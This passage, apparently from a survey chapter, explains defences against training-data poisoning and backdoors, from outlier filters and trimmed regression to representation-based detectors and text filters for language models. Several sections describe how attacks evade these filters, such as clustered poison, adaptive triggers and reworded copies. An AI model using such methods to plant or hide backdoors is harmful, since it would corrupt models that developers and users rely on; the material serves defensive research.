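$$|\langle x-\mu_y,\; \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle| \le s_y.$$

The angle brackets mean that matching coordinates are multiplied and the results added. The developer chooses the thresholds $r_y$ and $s_y$.

Suppose classes A and B have centroids at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the thresholds for class A are $r = 5$ for the sphere filter and $s = 8$ for the slab filter. A point at (3, 0) labelled A passes the sphere filter because its distance from the class A centroid is 3. The slab filter discards it because its slab score is 12, which is sensible since the point is close to the centroid of class B. A point at (0, 9) labelled A passes the slab filter with a score of 0, but the sphere filter discards it because its distance is 9.

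### Bounding the damage from poison that survives

Testing a filter against known attacks can't rule out a cleverer one, so Steinhardt and colleagues looked for an upper limit on what any attack could do. Their attacker knows the clean data and the filter, and adds $\varepsilon$ poisons for every clean example. (They measure poison relative to the clean data, so adding 30% makes the final dataset 23% poison.)

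The limit concerns the model's loss, a number that measures how badly it fits an example and is never negative. For any model $\theta$, the attacker does most harm by placing every poison at whichever point the model fits worst, among the points that pass the filter. With $n$ clean examples, $\ell$ for the loss on one example and $F$ for the set of points that pass, the total is

$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell(\theta; x, y) \;+\; \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

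Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so whatever poison the attacker chose, the trained model's total loss cannot exceed $U(\theta)$. Its loss on just the clean examples cannot exceed $U(\theta)$ either, because the losses on the poisoned points are never negative. This holds for every $\theta$, so the researchers searched for the model that gives the lowest limit. Their algorithm alternates between finding the worst surviving point for the current model and adjusting the model to fit that point. The points it finds also form a usable attack, which shows how close real damage can come to the limit.

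This applies to performance on new data if the dataset is large enough for loss on the clean training examples to approximate loss on test examples, and if the filter doesn't discard clean examples that matter to the model. The method also requires a convex loss, meaning one without misleading local minima, which rules out neural networks. It must run on clean data, which a developer under attack doesn't have, so Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a way to assess a defence at the design stage.

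They tested both filters together on support vector machines. The loss they used is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so a limit on average loss is also a limit on the error rate.

| Dataset | Test error without poison | Filter uses the true centroids | Filter estimates centroids from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 1% | At most 4% in attacks with up to 30% poison added; upper limit 7% | 40% with 30% added |
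| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 1% | At most 4% in attacks with up to 30% poison added; upper limit 10% | 22% with 30% added |
| IMDB (positive and negative film reviews) | 12% | 23% with 3% added | Not tested |

The IMDB film reviews were much easier to attack than the images, and so was a set of Enron emails used to train spam filters. The IMDB data has 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, and most of those words are little help in judging whether a review is positive. They give an attacker plenty of room to move points without crossing a threshold. For both text datasets, the strongest attack found also fell well short of the calculated limit on damage, so the worst possible attack may be more damaging.

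The last column is closer to practice, since real developers have to estimate the centroids from data that may contain poison. When attackers added no more than 5%, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that the image datasets were safe. At 30%, the poison moved the centroids enough to rotate the line between them, so the slab filter measured distance in the wrong direction. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) considers developers who avoid this by setting the filter with clean starting data that the attacker can't alter. But a filter can fail even with accurate centroids, since the IMDB attack succeeded against one that already had the true ones.

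### Judging examples by loss, neighbours or validation accuracy

A loss filter trains a model on all the data, discards the examples that the model fits worst, and trains again. This requires one additional training run. However, the first model has already learned from the poisoned examples, and a successful attack may make it fit them well.

A nearest-neighbour filter discards points that are far from their nearest neighbours, measured for example by the distance to the fifth-nearest. Unlike the sphere filter, it doesn't assume that each class forms a single cloud around its mean. Comparing every pair of examples means computing about 312 million distances for 25,000 film reviews and 5 × 10¹⁵ for 100 million documents, although approximate search methods need far fewer.

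RONI, which did poorly against groups of compromised sensors in the previous section, rejects any example that makes a model much less accurate on a validation set. Nelson and colleagues proposed it for spam filters in 2008. It suits spam because an attacker can put a whole dictionary into one email, and that email does measurable harm on its own. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) tested RONI against poisons that each have only a small effect. On house prices, the model's error was 18% higher with RONI than with no defence. RONI is also slow because it retrains a model to test each example. It took about 16 seconds on this dataset of 1,460 houses, and would be impractical for a large neural network.

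### Trimmed regression

Jagielski and colleagues studied linear regression, in which a model predicts a number, such as a price or a dose of medicine. Their defence, TRIM, searches for a subset of the data that a single model fits well. The developer first estimates how many examples are poisoned. TRIM then sets aside that many examples at random, fits a model to the rest, and measures the error on every example, including those it set aside. It keeps the examples with the smallest errors, refits the model, and repeats until the loss stops falling.

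Suppose the model predicts a single number, the honest values are 10, 11, 12 and 13, and an attacker adds 30. If TRIM begins with 10, 11, 12 and 30, their mean is 15.75. The four values closest to 15.75 are the honest ones, so TRIM drops the 30 and the mean settles at the correct 11.5. But if the attacker adds 14 and TRIM begins with 11, 12, 13 and 14, the mean is 12.5 and the value farthest from it is 10. TRIM therefore keeps the poisoned 14, discards the honest 10, and stops.

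Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on datasets of warfarin doses, loans and house prices, with poison making up to 20% of the training data. TRIM kept the mean squared error within 1% of an unpoisoned model's in almost every case, and in one case the error was 6.4% lower. Without a defence, an attack on the house-price data multiplied the error by 60. TRIM was also the fastest of the defences they compared, taking about 0.02 seconds per run.

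They also proved a limit that holds for any attack. Let $\alpha$ be the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. For ordinary linear regression, if TRIM finds the best possible subset, then on at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the clean examples,

$$\text{error with TRIM} \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \times \text{error of the unpoisoned model}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.2$, error on those examples rises by at most 25%. The limit doesn't cover the remaining fifth of the clean data, which the model could fit very badly. TRIM may also settle on a suboptimal subset, as it did with the 14. The attacks in the experiments were the strongest that Jagielski and colleagues had found against undefended models, so the results don't show how well TRIM would work against an attack designed to evade it.

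In practice, the larger problem is that the developer doesn't know how many poisoned points there are. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, poisoned the same three kinds of data at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with estimates from 0% to 10%. The error rose both when the estimate was too low, because poison stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because TRIM discarded good data. Their variant, iTrim, searches for a suitable estimate, and they report that it consistently does better than TRIM across 26 datasets.

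Müller and colleagues chose the warfarin data because a wrong dose of this blood thinner can cause bleeding or clots. Each of the dataset's 59 contributors supplied 1.7% of it on average. Adding roughly that much poison (2%) raised the median error across seven kinds of model from 8.49 to 11.07, and typically cut the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose by about a fifth. The error of Huber regression, an older statistical method that gives large errors less weight, rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. But this is weak evidence that the method would withstand a different attack on another dataset. In Jagielski and colleagues' tests on house prices, a stronger attack left Huber regression with over three times the error of an undefended model.

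### Poison designed to pass the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past outlier filters. They tested five filters one at a time, set each to discard the most unusual 5% of every class, and let the attacker add 3% poisoned data. Older attacks that ignored filtering failed. Against the filter that worked best on each dataset, the new attacks raised the test error of a spam classifier trained on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier trained on IMDB from 12% to 29%.

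The Enron training set has 4,137 emails, so 3% poisoning amounts to about 124 poisoned emails. Each filter discarded about 213 emails, more than enough to remove all the poisoned ones, but most of the emails it discarded were legitimate.

Poisoned points can evade outlier filters largely because they are clustered. A nearest-neighbour filter flags a point that is far from everything else, but it misses a tight group of such points because each has close neighbours in the group. Clustering also helps poison pass a loss filter, since fitting a whole group reduces a model's total loss more than fitting one stray point. Koh and colleagues proved that, for the simple classifiers they studied, an attacker can gather the poison at one location per class without making the attack less effective. Deleting exact duplicates does little to help, because an attacker can vary the points slightly.

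Clustering the poisoned points works less well against sphere and slab filters, because 3% of the data can't move a class's centroid far. The attacks on these filters instead placed the poison just inside the thresholds, using the weakness shown in the opening example.

| Filter | What it discards | How much it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Points far from their class centroid | Essential, because without it poison could lie at any distance and change the model arbitrarily |
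| Slab | Points far from their centroid along the line between classes | Lowered the error by a few percentage points on every dataset |
| Loss | Points that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Lowered the error on Enron by a few points, and by more when the attacker misjudged the training method |
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | Points that don't fit the main patterns of variation in the data | Added little |
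| Nearest neighbour | Points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Added little |

The attacker in these experiments had the unusual advantage of knowing the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. When Koh and colleagues changed the developer's training method or loss function without adjusting the attack, most filters did no better, but the loss filter reduced the damage considerably. Some of the poisoned emails might also look odd to a person, since the attack only had to produce plausible word counts, not grammatical sentences.

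Stronger regularisation and more sophisticated outlier detectors may not help. Regularisation penalises large weights, which limits how far any single example can change a model. But against the sphere filter, stronger regularisation generally made the attacks more damaging, apparently because the model could not fit the clean and poisoned examples together as easily. Koh and colleagues point out that even a detector with a perfect description of the clean data wouldn't stop an attacker from skewing the data's averages with individually plausible points.

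The results also varied by dataset. With 3% poison, error rose from 1% to 8% on Dogfish but hardly changed on MNIST-1-7. Koh and colleagues suspect that data is harder to attack when it has fewer features and well-separated classes, but they leave the question open. All these experiments used linear models, so they don't show how well the attacks or the filters would work with neural networks.

### The cost in rare but honest data

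A filter that always discards the most unusual 5% of examples removes legitimate data even when nobody has attacked, and the examples it removes are not a random sample. Suppose 2% of the legitimate mail in a spam filter's training data is in Welsh and the rest is in English. The Welsh emails use different words from the average email, so a sphere filter could discard all of them. If the model then marked every Welsh email as spam, its accuracy on legitimate mail would drop by only about two percentage points, which a developer might accept in exchange for security. Measuring accuracy separately for each language would reveal the damage, as would checking which emails the filter had removed.

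A nearest-neighbour filter would probably keep the Welsh emails because they resemble one another. It keeps clustered poison for the same reason, so the distances cannot distinguish a small honest group from a coordinated attack.

In one variant that Koh and colleagues describe, the filter measures each point's distance only from a trusted set, so poisoned points can no longer make each other look normal. But if the trusted set contains no Welsh emails, the filter may discard every Welsh email. Koh and colleagues leave open whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without rejecting honest data that the set does not cover.

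Few studies have measured this harm. Müller and colleagues' experiment shows that overestimating the amount of poison raises average error, but it doesn't show which patients are affected. Patients who need unusual doses seem the most likely to be harmed, because a model fitted to everyone else would make large errors on them and TRIM would discard their records first. The harm could be even greater for language models if rare examples carry much of the signal in text, as Halder and colleagues suggest.

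### Backdoors and clean-label poison

These experiments tested only broad poisoning. Koh and colleagues discussed backdoors and clean-label attacks but did not test the filters against them, and Jagielski and colleagues left attacks on specific predictions to future work. There are good reasons to expect the filters to do worse against these other attacks.

The backdoor in *BadNets* needed only one bright pixel as its trigger. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and clean pictures of a digit typically lie 6 units from their class mean, brightening a normally black pixel increases that distance to only $\sqrt{36+1} \approx 6.08$. A sphere or slab filter might still catch some of these poisons by their false labels, since a 1 labelled as a 5 may be far from the average 5. A loss filter would have trouble once the network had learned the trigger, because the poisons would then have very low loss.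 RONI, like testing by source, would miss them unless its validation set contained the trigger.

Clean-label poison, such as the altered frog pictures, is even harder for these filters to detect because its labels are correct and its pixels barely differ from those of ordinary pictures. It can stand out more in a network's internal representations, so some defences apply outlier tests there instead.

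## Finding poison in a model's internal representations

The bright pixel in *BadNets* barely changes a picture's distance from its class average, but it can have a large effect inside a network trained on the poisoned data. Suppose an attacker adds such a pixel to pictures of trucks and labels them "deer". Nothing else about a truck suggests a deer, so the network must give the pixel a lot of weight to fit these labels. In the later layers, the pixel strongly affects the representation of every picture that contains it. Ordinary pictures of deer don't contain the pixel, so the poisoned trucks may form a separate group.

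Outlier tests can find poisoned examples in a network's representations even when they fail on the raw pixels. The developer trains a network on the untrusted data, uses its representations to find and remove suspicious examples, and trains a new network on the rest. This roughly doubles the training time, which hardly matters for a small image classifier but could turn a three-month run into a six-month one. The method works only if the first network learns the backdoor, because otherwise the trigger has little effect on the representations.

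### Activation Clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, divide each class into two groups and test whether one of them is poison.

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through the network and record its representation in the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the representations by class and compress each one to ten numbers.
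4. Split each class into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method.
5. Decide whether either group is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means also splits a clean class in two. The test that takes the least computation is comparing the sizes of the two groups, which works because clean classes tend to split fairly evenly, while poison tends to fill a smaller group. But one clean class of handwritten digits split 30/70, and a class of road signs that was 30% poison split 29/71. Chen and colleagues also tried the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned classes at least 0.15, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10.

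A test that takes more computation worked best. The developer trains another network without the suspicious group, then uses it to classify that group. If the group consists of stop signs that an attacker labelled as speed limits, the new network should recognise many of them as stop signs. The score is the number of examples that get the label they had in the training data, divided by the number that get the most common other label. Poisoned groups scored at most 0.13 and clean groups at least 3.5, so the default threshold of 1 separated them.

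With 10% of each class of digits poisoned, clustering the representations sorted 99.97% of examples correctly into poison and clean data, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also made no mistakes on a set of US road signs or on film reviews in which the trigger was a made-up signature at the end. Chen and colleagues then merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to test whether the clusters would separate the digits instead of the poison, and accuracy stayed at about 99.9%.

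All these experiments poisoned a large share of the affected class, between 10% and 33%. Subtler triggers may also be harder to find. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single-pixel trigger in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 5,000 small training pictures in each of ten classes. In that example, the representations of poisoned and clean pictures don't separate well.

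Chen and colleagues also found a way to avoid the second full training run. They gave the poisoned digits their correct labels and continued training the same network on those digits alone. This took 14 passes through the relabelled digits, whereas training from scratch took 80 passes through the whole dataset. The network's error on a mixture of clean and poisoned digits fell from over 30% to under 2% in every class.

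### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead of dividing the class into groups. Write $R(x_i)$ for the representation of example $x_i$, and $\hat{R}$ for the mean representation of its class. The filter subtracts the mean from every representation and finds the direction $v$ along which the results vary most, called the top singular direction. The score is the squared distance from the mean along that direction:

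$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat{R})\cdot v\big)^2.$$

If the developer thinks there are at most $m$ poisons, the filter removes the $1.5m$ examples with the highest scores from each class. The developer then trains a new network on the remaining data.

Suppose a class has ten pictures, each represented by two numbers. Eight clean pictures lie at (1, 2), (1, 4), (3, 2) and (3, 4), two at each point, and two poisons lie at (7, 2) and (7, 4). The mean is (3, 3). After the filter subtracts it, the squared horizontal values add up to 48 and the squared vertical values to 10, so $v$ is horizontal. Each poison scores $(7-3)^2 = 16$, while the clean pictures score 4 or 0. With $m = 2$, the filter removes three pictures: the two poisons and one clean picture.

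Tran and colleagues proved that this works if the poison's mean is far enough from the clean mean. Let $\rho$ be the share of the class that is poison, and let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. A threshold on the score then separates nearly all the poison from nearly all the clean data whenever

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\rho}.$$

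The formula requires the means to be about $7.7\sigma$ apart if 10% of the class is poison, and about $24.5\sigma$ apart if 1% is. The filter can succeed at smaller distances, and Tran and colleagues didn't try to find the best constant. A few poisons are harder to find than many because they contribute less to the overall variation, so the top direction is less likely to point towards them.

In the main experiments on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. With 500, the filter left at most seven in the training data. With 250, it usually left ten or fewer, but in one case left 57. Retraining in that case still cut the attack's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data, so the 57 remaining images were apparently too few to plant that backdoor again. The filter failed when they applied it directly to the pixels.

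The developer doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the filter removes examples from all ten classes. With $m = 250$, it discards 3,750 pictures. At least 3,500 of these are clean, which is 7% of the clean training data, but accuracy on clean test pictures barely changed.

### Robust estimation in SPECTRE

The direction in which a class varies most may have nothing to do with the poison. If the vertical values in the example above were 0 and 6 instead of 2 and 4, their squared distances from the mean would add up to 90, so $v$ would be vertical and all ten pictures would score 9. The filter could not then tell the poisons from the clean pictures, even though they would be as far apart as before.

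*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) corrects this by rescaling the representations so that clean data varies equally in every direction, a step called whitening. The clean pictures in the example have a mean of (2, 3), with a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 3 vertically. After SPECTRE subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviations, every clean picture is 1 unit from zero on each axis, while the poisons are 5 units away horizontally. The top direction is horizontal again, and the poisons score 25 while the clean pictures score 1.

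Since the developer can't tell which pictures are clean, SPECTRE uses robust statistics to estimate the mean and covariance (how much the data varies in each direction and how the directions are correlated). A small share of outliers can't move these estimates far, at least if the clean data follows a normal distribution. Each representation has 4,096 numbers, so reliable estimates would require far more pictures than the 5,000 in each CIFAR-10 class. SPECTRE therefore compresses the representations first, choosing the number of dimensions automatically.

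After whitening, the final score combines a picture's total distance from the mean with its distance along the top direction, giving extra weight to the directions that still vary most. In a test with 500 poisoned pictures, using only the top direction left 118 of them in the data, while the combined score left none.

Hayase and colleagues compared the two filters on CIFAR-10, using trucks labelled as deer. These are the attack success rates before filtering and after retraining on the filtered data:

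| Trigger | Poisons | No defence | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| One of three pixels in each poison, all three at test time | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Faint wave pattern | 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 0.1% |

With 125 single-pixel poisons, Spectral Signatures made the attack more successful, because it discarded clean pictures of deer and kept the poisons. Tran and colleagues had used the same dataset and removed backdoors made with 250 poisons, so the defence's success seems to depend a good deal on the choice of trigger and classes.

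SPECTRE also caught every poison in nine tests of Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor, each with 62, 125 or 250 poisons. Spectral Signatures caught none in the tests with 62 poisons and at most 28 in those with 125. Hayase and colleagues gave the filters the true number of poisons, which a real developer wouldn't know, but they report that SPECTRE's results depended little on that number.

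Another team had less success with SPECTRE on distilled datasets, small synthetic datasets that stand in for much larger ones. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), SPECTRE separated poison from clean data on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but not on CIFAR-10. On STL10, its detection accuracy never exceeded 50%.

### Comparing neighbours' labels

The poisoned frog described earlier has a representation close to its target airplane's, so most of its neighbours are probably airplanes too. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses this to find the frog. For each training example, the filter finds the $k$ examples with the closest representations and checks their labels. If the example's own label isn't the most common one among them, the filter removes the example.

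Suppose two poisoned frogs lie among the airplanes and $k = 3$. Each poison has at most one other poison among its three nearest neighbours, so at least two of the three are labelled "airplane" and the filter removes both poisons. More generally, the poisons can't form a majority if $k$ is more than twice their number. The developer doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to between one and two times the number of examples in a class. If $k$ is much larger, the neighbourhood includes too many examples from other classes, and the filter starts to remove good data.

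They tested the filter on two clean-label attacks against CIFAR-10 classifiers. One used feature collisions like the frog's, with 50 poisons per attack. The filter removed 799 of 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean pictures. Discarding the pictures farthest from the mean representation of their class caught only 395 of the poisons. The other attack surrounds the target with a few poisons instead of placing them right beside it. With five poisons in each fine-tuning set of about 500 pictures, the filter caught all 510 poisons across 102 sets, but also removed 4.3% of the clean pictures. Neither attack succeeded after filtering.

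The network supplying the representations had been pretrained on clean data, which gave the defender an important advantage. This setup is realistic for someone fine-tuning a trusted model, and it means filtering doesn't require an extra training run. Someone training from scratch on untrusted data wouldn't have such a network.

The filter also worked less well when the target's true class was less than about 70% as large as the others, because the poisons had too few correctly labelled neighbours. Peri and colleagues fixed this by duplicating pictures in the smaller classes before filtering. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), a study of a later clean-label attack, found that most poisons went undetected when they outnumbered the target class's pictures in the fine-tuning set. Stopping the attack completely required a $k$ above 150, and the filter then discarded more than 70 pictures, 45 of them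 clean. Attacks that don't rely on nearby representations, such as gradient matching, may not put their poisons among neighbours with a different label.

### Poison that blends in with clean data

Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE all depend on poisoned and clean examples having separable representations. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to prevent this separation without controlling the training process. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) found a way that requires control of only a small part of the data.

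Their adaptive attacks add the trigger to some pictures but keep the correct labels. The network then has to use the trigger together with the rest of the picture, so its representations of poisoned pictures look more like those of clean ones. Using weaker and more varied triggers in the training data also keeps the poisoned pictures from forming a tight group.

In most of these tests, Qi and colleagues planted 150 mislabelled poisons (0.3% of the training set) in CIFAR-10. For each filter, the table gives the share of poisons caught and then the attack success rate after retraining.

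| Attack | Success with no defence | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 99.9% | 100% caught, 1.1% success | 98.0% caught, 1.3% success | 100% caught, 0.8% success |
| Faint image blended into the picture | 89.0% | 0% caught, 87.8% success | 53.8% caught, 58.6% success | 96.4% caught, 5.7% success |
| Clean-label backdoor | 93.6% | 33.3% caught, 62.2% success | 94.4% caught, 40.8% success | 100% caught, 1.6% success |
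| Adaptive attack with a blended image | 76.5% | 0% caught, 76.0% success | 13.3% caught, 62.0% success | 6.9% caught, 69.0% success |
| Adaptive attack with small patches | 97.5% | 0% caught, 97.5% success | 10.0% caught, 93.1% success | 0% caught, 94.8% success |

The figures are averages of three runs, which can hide large differences between them. Activation Clustering's 33.3% on the clean-label backdoor probably means it caught all the poison in one run and none in the other two. A high average can also be misleading. Spectral Signatures caught 94.4% of the clean-label poison, yet the attack still succeeded 40.8% of the time after retraining.

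SPECTRE stopped the older attacks while discarding only about 0.2% of the clean pictures, but it failed against both adaptive attacks. The filters began to detect the poisons in these adaptive attacks when Qi and colleagues used about 1,000 of them, because so many examples with the trigger gave the network a strong pattern to learn. Adding more correctly labelled pictures with the trigger also made the backdoor less effective. The poisons' representations still differed slightly from those of clean data. Qi and colleagues could partly separate the two with a boundary drawn using the true labels of the poisons, but a developer wouldn't have those labels.

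Other attacks also avoid Spectral Signatures. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisons carry correct labels and don't visibly contain the trigger. The researchers told the filter which class was poisoned and let it flag 135 of the 800 pictures, which included 100 poisons. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisons, and in the best case it found almost half.

### Telling a trigger from a natural feature

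Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) raise a more general objection in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing any labels. A classifier trained on the altered images became more likely to label anything wearing a hat as a cat. The hats worked as a backdoor trigger, but a cat in a hat is also a plausible photograph with a correct label. A clean dataset could teach a network the same association if photographers happened to put hats on cats more often than on dogs.

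Such triggers already exist in unpoisoned data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label the whole photograph "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to predict "deer". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell from the data alone whether a pattern is a backdoor or a natural feature, so every defence must assume something about the attack or the clean data. The filters above assume that poison has separable representations. Other defences assume that triggers are small, or that poison doesn't improve accuracy on clean examples. Each defence fails against an attack that violates its assumption.

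An experiment in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) supports this. The researchers searched normally trained networks for triggers, then ran Activation Clustering on sets of clean pictures and on sets that also included pictures with those triggers. The two groups' silhouette scores overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the sets with triggers.

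Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the network's average performance on examples with some feature when $k$ of its training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such example:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

The network learns a great deal about pictures with a given trigger from a few of them, but one more picture with grass in it adds very little. The method flags examples that contain the strongest feature. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, so a developer would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

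That is a sensible way to rank threats, but the filter may remove honest data. For example, a rare breed of dog could be a strong feature, because a few photographs of it quickly improve accuracy on that breed. Measuring strength directly also takes a lot of computation. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset to illustrate the idea, although their practical detection method uses an approximation that needs less computation.

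The objection rules out a filter that works against every backdoor without assumptions, but a filter could still catch the attacks a particular developer is likely to face. Some developers might also want to remove the link between hats and cats regardless of who created it, since an attacker could exploit it.

### Using a small trusted set

Two methods published in 2023, confusion training and ASSET, address the separability problem by training the first network specifically to expose the poison, rather than relying on ordinary training to separate it. Both need a small set of examples that the developer knows to be clean.

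In confusion training, the developer gives the trusted examples random labels and trains on them together with the untrusted data. A trusted picture of a deer might have the label "ship", which contradicts what the network would normally learn about deer. After enough of these contradictions, the network can no longer use ordinary features to predict labels. But the trusted pictures don't contain the trigger, so nothing contradicts the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. If the network's prediction still matches an untrusted example's label, the developer treats that example as likely poison.

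ASSET trains a network to have low loss on the trusted set and high loss on the untrusted set. These goals largely cancel out for clean examples, because similar examples appear in both sets. Poisons have no counterpart in the trusted set, so their loss rises and they stand out.

These methods need trusted data, so they lose one of the main advantages of Activation Clustering. The trusted set must be varied as well as clean. If it contains no pictures of hats, confusion training cannot break the link between hats and cats, whether an attacker or ordinary photographers created it. ASSET could similarly mistake rare but legitimate pictures for poison, as with the Welsh emails earlier.

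### Code and multimodal models

Most of the evidence for these filters comes from small image classifiers with a fixed list of classes. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies Spectral Signatures to models of program code. Without a defence, every attack tested on these models succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. The filters can also fail on text when another language model wrote the poison.

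Training data that pairs images with text is harder to filter. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures both begin by sorting examples by class, but a photograph with a free-form caption has no class label. A developer would first have to group the captions, and a poor grouping could scatter the poisoned examples across groups or mix them with very different clean examples.

These models also compute representations in several places, including an image encoder, a language model and the layers that connect them. In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that a defender can't assume which type of input an attacker has tampered with. Their survey lists Spectral Signatures among the defences developed for models that take one type of input. For multimodal models, it concentrates on safety fine-tuning, preference training and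 methods that need no further training.

The survey also describes backdoors whose triggers combine an image with text, each harmless on its own. The first of these, from 2022, puts one part of the trigger in a picture and the other in a question about it. A filter that examined only the image encoder's representations would miss the part in the question.

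## Filtering text for language models

Web pages have no class labels, so developers of language models rely mostly on filters that examine the text. Some of these filters cost too much to run on such large training sets.

As a rule of thumb, a language model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token, and about six to train on it. Training a model with 13 billion parameters, the largest size in Souly and colleagues' experiments, therefore takes about 78 billion operations per token. The table compares the computation several filters need with that figure.

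| Filter | Computing, relative to training the model | Practical for |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates, counting words, scoring quality with a small classifier | Well under 1% | Pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Perplexity, from one reading by a model with 124 million parameters | 0.3% | Pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Perplexity with each word removed in turn, in 20-word sentences | 7% | Fine-tuning, or part of a pretraining set |
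| Review by a model with 8 billion parameters | 21% | Fine-tuning, or samples of a pretraining set |
| Paraphrasing by the same model | 41% | Fine-tuning |

These are rough estimates. They leave out the instructions that a reviewing model reads with each document, and models write more slowly than they read. Filtering takes less compute relative to training as the trained model gets larger, but developers who filter a raw crawl have to process far more text than they train on.

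Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to run any of these filters on. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a commercial model to review and paraphrase datasets built from a set of 52,000 examples. The whole study, including training runs, cost several thousand dollars.

### Duplicates, quality scores and perplexity

Developers remove duplicates mainly because repeated text wastes training compute. Hashes find exact copies, and MinHash finds pages that share most of their text. Deduplication also reduces thousands of copies of a planted comment to one. But an attacker can use software to reword each copy, and 250 documents that share only a short trigger phrase would not count as duplicates.

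Quality filters usually start with simple rules, such as discarding pages that are very short or full of symbols. A small classifier then scores how closely each remaining page resembles text that the developer considers good. These filters can remove poison by accident, which accounted for most of the losses in Graf and colleagues' comment-section simulation. Gibberish is likely to score low, but a planted claim in ordinary prose may score as high as the text around it.

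Perplexity filters measure how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$P = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to token $i$ after reading the ones before it. This also works well on gibberish but can miss a single strange word in a long text. Suppose a model gives each ordinary token a probability of 1 in 50 and a made-up trigger word 1 in a million. Adding the trigger raises the perplexity of a ten-token sentence from 50 to about 135. In a 500-token document, it raises perplexity only to 51.

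ONION, a filter from 2021, deals with this by testing one word at a time. It removes each word in turn and measures how far the perplexity falls:

$$s_i = P(\text{text}) - P(\text{text without word } i).$$

ONION scores each word by how much the sentence's perplexity under a small language model falls when the word is removed, then deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold. For example, if removing a trigger lowers the perplexity from 135 to 50, the trigger scores 85. ONION was designed to clean the inputs to a finished model, but a developer can use the same score on training data. It may also delete rare names, technical terms and words from other languages, since these can raise perplexity too.

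### Comparing word counts

A trigger that appears in many poisoned examples will be more common in the poisoned dataset than in ordinary text. Draganov and colleagues' word-frequency filter compares the suspect dataset with a reference dataset and gives each word $w$ the ratio

$$\frac{f_{\text{suspect}}(w)}{f_{\text{reference}}(w) + 1/n},$$

where $f$ is the word's share of all the words in a dataset and $n$ is the size of the reference. The $1/n$ prevents division by zero. The filter discards any example that contains a word with a ratio above a threshold, which the researchers set so that it would flag at most 5% of a separate clean dataset.

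Suppose each dataset has a million words. A made-up trigger that appears 100 times in the suspect data and never in the reference gets a ratio of 100. The word "excellent", which appears 120 times in the suspect data and 100 times in the reference, gets about 1.2. The filter easily flags the made-up trigger, but an attack that makes many common words slightly more frequent could stay below any practical threshold.

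### Judges and paraphrasing

A language model can also review the data for meaning, which word counts ignore. In Draganov and colleagues' version, the model first reads up to 1,000 random examples and writes a description of anything suspicious. It then checks every example in the dataset against that description. If the poison is rare, the sample may contain none of it, and the description would then be of little use.

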